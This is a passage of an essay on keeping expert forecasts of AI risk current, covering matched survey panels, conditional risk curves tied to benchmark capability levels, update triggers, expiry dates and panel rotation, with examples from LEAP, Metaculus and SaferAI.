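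Recalibration needs care when the question is about a catastrophe. A common version replaces a probability p with pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ). With a = 2, this raises 70% to 84%, which makes sense if each forecaster holds a different piece of the evidence. The same formula cuts a 5% risk of extinction to 0.28%. An organiser who chose the value of a using questions about elections and wars would have no evidence that the extinction estimate should shrink that much.

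Weighting forecasters by their track records can add very little once a pool favours recent forecasts. Until November 2024, Metaculus published a second prediction alongside its community prediction, using a more sophisticated model to weight users. On questions that resolved in 2021, the second prediction had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction. Old forecasts can also distort track records. A commenter on *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* suggested that the best forecasters may look worse than the crowd because they often don't update their old predictions.

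An unchanged answer may mean that the expert has rechecked it and still agrees, or that they haven't looked at it again. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* describes a button that records the old number with a new date. Forecasters can also withdraw a prediction, which removes it from the community prediction from then on. A panel on AI risk could copy both features with very little effort, and its organiser would then need to discount only the unconfirmed answers.

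### Asking again

LEAP's repeated question about AI's impact by 2040 shows how much a panel's answers can change in nine months. Its scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 participants who answered both times, the experts' mean rose by 0.20 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' by 0.39 to 7.89. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

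The gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Among matched experts, 53% thought level 8 was the most likely, up from 38%. Superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

Much of the individual movement was probably noise. Of the participants who moved by more than one level, nearly as many went down as up, even though AI progress mostly exceeded forecasts in those months. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, the shares who moved that far in each direction imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels, several times the average shift. Asking a small random group again after two weeks, when little has happened, would show how much answers vary on their own. At that standard deviation, an organiser needs about 80 people who answered both times to distinguish a shift of 0.2 levels from no change.

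Matching respondents across rounds also helps show whether an average moved because people changed their minds or because different people answered. Suppose a first round has 60 sceptics who put some risk at 2% and 40 worried experts who put it at 20%, for a mean of 9.2%. If half the sceptics skip the second round and nobody changes their answer, the mean rises to 12.3%. Comparing only the 70 people who answered twice correctly shows no change. But people who stay on a panel may follow AI more closely than those who leave, so the organiser should report newcomers' answers separately as a check. This comparison isn't possible with surveys that recruit a new sample each round, such as AI Impacts' in 2022 and 2023.

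Other fields have been repeating expert elicitations for longer. Ryan Wiser and colleagues asked specialists about the future cost of wind power in 2015 and again in 2020. Costs had fallen far faster than the first group expected, and the second group forecast costs for 2050 that were about half what the first group had forecast. Jonathan Bamber, Willy Aspinall and colleagues asked experts about melting ice sheets again in 2018, several years after their first elicitation, and found that experts had become less certain. On Montserrat, where a volcano began erupting in 1995, a scientific committee used Cooke's method to reassess the danger roughly every six months for much of the eruption.

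In wind power, a five-year gap left planners with forecasts that market changes had already made outdated. The ice-sheet result shows that a wider range need not mean the update failed, since new research can reveal uncertainty that an earlier panel missed. Montserrat is the closest match to AI risk, because the danger could change within months and people nearby needed a current estimate.

Even six months is too long for some AI questions. LEAP's spring 2026 survey ran from 20 April to 11 May, and its forecasts of METR's end-of-year time horizon were nearly out of date by 8 May, when METR published a new result. Most participants answered too early to have seen that result, but those who answered in the last three days could have. An organiser can record when each answer arrived, report early and late answers separately, and invite the early group to revise.

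The next survey closed on 10 June, also just before relevant news. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as a yes, because both models were already out, but the news might have changed the answers.

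### Risk as a function of capability

An organiser can make answers last longer by asking what the risk would be at several levels of AI capability. When a new model appears, the organiser looks up the answer for its level. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out how the non-profit SaferAI does this. Analysts split a scenario into factors, such as the number of attackers or the chance that one step of an attack succeeds. For each factor, they choose a relevant benchmark, rank its tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each of these tasks, they ask experts what the factor's value would be if that were the hardest task an AI model could reliably solve.

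The experts follow the IDEA protocol. For each level they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. Analysts interpolate between the five levels and run simulations to combine the factors.

In an invented scenario, 20 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, and each success causes $1 million of damage. Experts think an attempt would succeed 15% of the time if the best model could solve tasks up to level 2, and 40% of the time if it could solve tasks up to level 4. When a model reaches level 4, the organiser can raise the estimate of expected damage from $30 million to $80 million a year without reconvening the panel. If AI also attracts more attackers, the organiser can read that change from a separate curve.

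Murray and colleagues applied this to cyberattacks with two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. In seven of their nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of late 2025 than without AI, and higher still with systems that could solve every task in both benchmarks. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* similarly uses historical cases and expert judgment to turn test results into risk estimates.

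The curve also becomes outdated, partly because models saturate the benchmark. SaferAI chooses benchmarks that leading models are still far from completing, but the best Cybench score had already reached 82% by the end of 2025. Once models solve every task, the curve gives the same risk for every later model, however capable. The curve is also least certain at the top, where the estimates matter most for future models, because the cybersecurity experts disagreed more as the tasks got harder.

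Defences change as well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that most risk models show a single likely attack against an assumed defence, although attackers and defenders both change their methods from month to month. The meaning of a benchmark score can also change. An expert may assume that a model able to solve a hard task has broad hacking skill, but a later model may have trained on similar tasks and have much narrower skills.

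LEAP uses broader conditions. It asked for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe in a world of slow AI progress up to 2030 and in a world of rapid progress:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the increase as roughly fivefold, which is about right for the two later dates but too low for 2030. Someone who gave rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress an 80% chance would put the risk by 2030 at 0.26%. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% would roughly double this to 0.54%, even if their estimate of the risk in each scenario stayed the same.

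The panel's overall estimates were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Both are consistent with those conditional answers and a chance of rapid progress of about 25%, if we ignore the scenario of moderate progress. This calculation is rough because it mixes medians from different questions. But if one overall estimate implied a 10% chance of rapid progress and the other 80%, an organiser would know that at least one answer needed to be rechecked.

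Some conditional forecasts can be scored soon. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The median expert expected losses of $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion by 2031 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and $31 billion and $70 billion if it is rapid. If progress is clearly rapid but losses stay near the slow-progress forecast, the experts overestimated how much AI capability increases harm. That would be a reason to renew their judgment of that link, even if their views on the pace of AI had been right.

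The 2025 biorisk study is the clearest example of a conditional estimate remaining useful after a forecast proved wrong. Its specialists put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 could already do it by April 2025. Anyone who had asked only for the overall risk would have had the 0.3% estimate and no way to update it.

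However, replacing 0.3% with 1.5% may go too far. The specialists had imagined that a model able to pass the test would arrive in the 2030s, perhaps with many other abilities. On learning that a 2025 model had passed, some might decide that the test is a weaker sign of danger than they had thought. Others might keep the 1.5% or raise it, because AI was moving faster than they had realised. The conditional 1.5% is a better temporary estimate than the old overall 0.3%, but a model passing so early is a reason to ask the specialists again.

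The study also asked about safeguards. The median specialist put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. With protections against misuse of AI models and a legal duty for companies selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, the median estimate fell back to 0.4%. An estimate like this should list the safeguards it assumes, so that it lapses if a company drops one of them.

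Experts can also commit to their updates before the evidence arrives. In August 2025, the company Active Site was running a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory biology. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, who predicted the trial's result and stated how each possible result would change their estimates of biological risk. When such a trial ends, the organiser can immediately use the estimates given for the result that occurred. Asking the experts again would show whether they update as they said they would.

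### Triggers, expiry dates and rotation

The experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* disagreed on how often to update a risk model. They generally agreed that changes in the evidence should prompt an update, and that a fixed schedule alone would be too slow in some periods and wasteful in others. Their examples were a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, a new test result and the failure of a core assumption. They also wanted modellers to keep a list of their assumptions, with the evidence and level of confidence for each.

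That list can help with expert answers too. If an expert gave a low risk because AI "can't find new software vulnerabilities", the organiser should record that the answer depends on that claim. Once the claim is false, the organiser should remove the answer from the pool until the expert renews it, even if it is only a month old. An older answer that depends on the slow pace of legislation might still be valid. The organiser should keep expired answers on file with their dates so they can still be scored.

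Triggers for reconvening a panel need numerical thresholds, or people will argue about whether an event was important enough. One option is to reconvene when an indicator passes the 90th percentile of the panel's own forecast. With ten independent indicators and a well-calibrated panel, at least one would pass by chance 65% of the time, at least two 26% of the time, and at least three 7% of the time. Requiring three would therefore make false alarms rare. However, AI benchmarks tend to rise together, so three breaches could reflect a single surprise, though one that large would still be worth asking the panel about.

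Triggers alone would miss gradual change. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's results suggest that forecasters catch up quickly after a shock everyone notices but fall behind when conditions seem calm, which is when no trigger fires. Judgments should therefore also have an expiry date, based on how quickly answers of that type have changed before. LEAP's time-horizon forecasts were nearly overtaken within 18 days, so three months is already a long expiry period for benchmark questions. Its answers about impact by 2040 changed so little in nine months that a year seems reasonable for those.

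Renewing a judgment can introduce bias, because experts who see their old answer may adjust it too little. Hiding the old answer avoids this but adds noise, because experts may forget how they reached it and give a different number for no reason. An organiser can measure both effects by showing a random half of the panel their old answers. If the experts who see their old answers change them less on average, anchoring is a likely cause. If both halves change their answers equally on average, but the changes are more scattered among those who didn't see their old answers, showing the answers is mainly reducing noise.

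SaferAI ran a small test of whether experts accept whatever numbers they are shown. It gave a cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities to check, having falsified three of them along with the reasoning behind them, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, but he was only one person, and people may find it harder to reject their own numbers than someone else's.

Rotating panel members brings in people who have no old answer to defend. If an organiser replaces a third of the members each round, everyone serves for three rounds and two thirds of the panel can be matched with their own answers from the round before. A panel of 120 would then have the 80 or so matched people needed to detect a shift of 0.2 on a scale like LEAP's. If newcomers give very different answers from returning members of the same background, the returning members may be anchored to their old answers, or the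 newcomers may lack something the others learned in earlier discussions. Having both groups exchange reasons before giving a final private answer can help show which explanation is right.

Rotation also shortens each member's record. Someone who answers 20 resolvable questions a round leaves after answering 60, which is enough to show large differences in skill but not small ones. The organiser can keep some of the most accurate members for longer, as long as newcomers still make up enough of the panel to show when the regulars have stopped updating their views.
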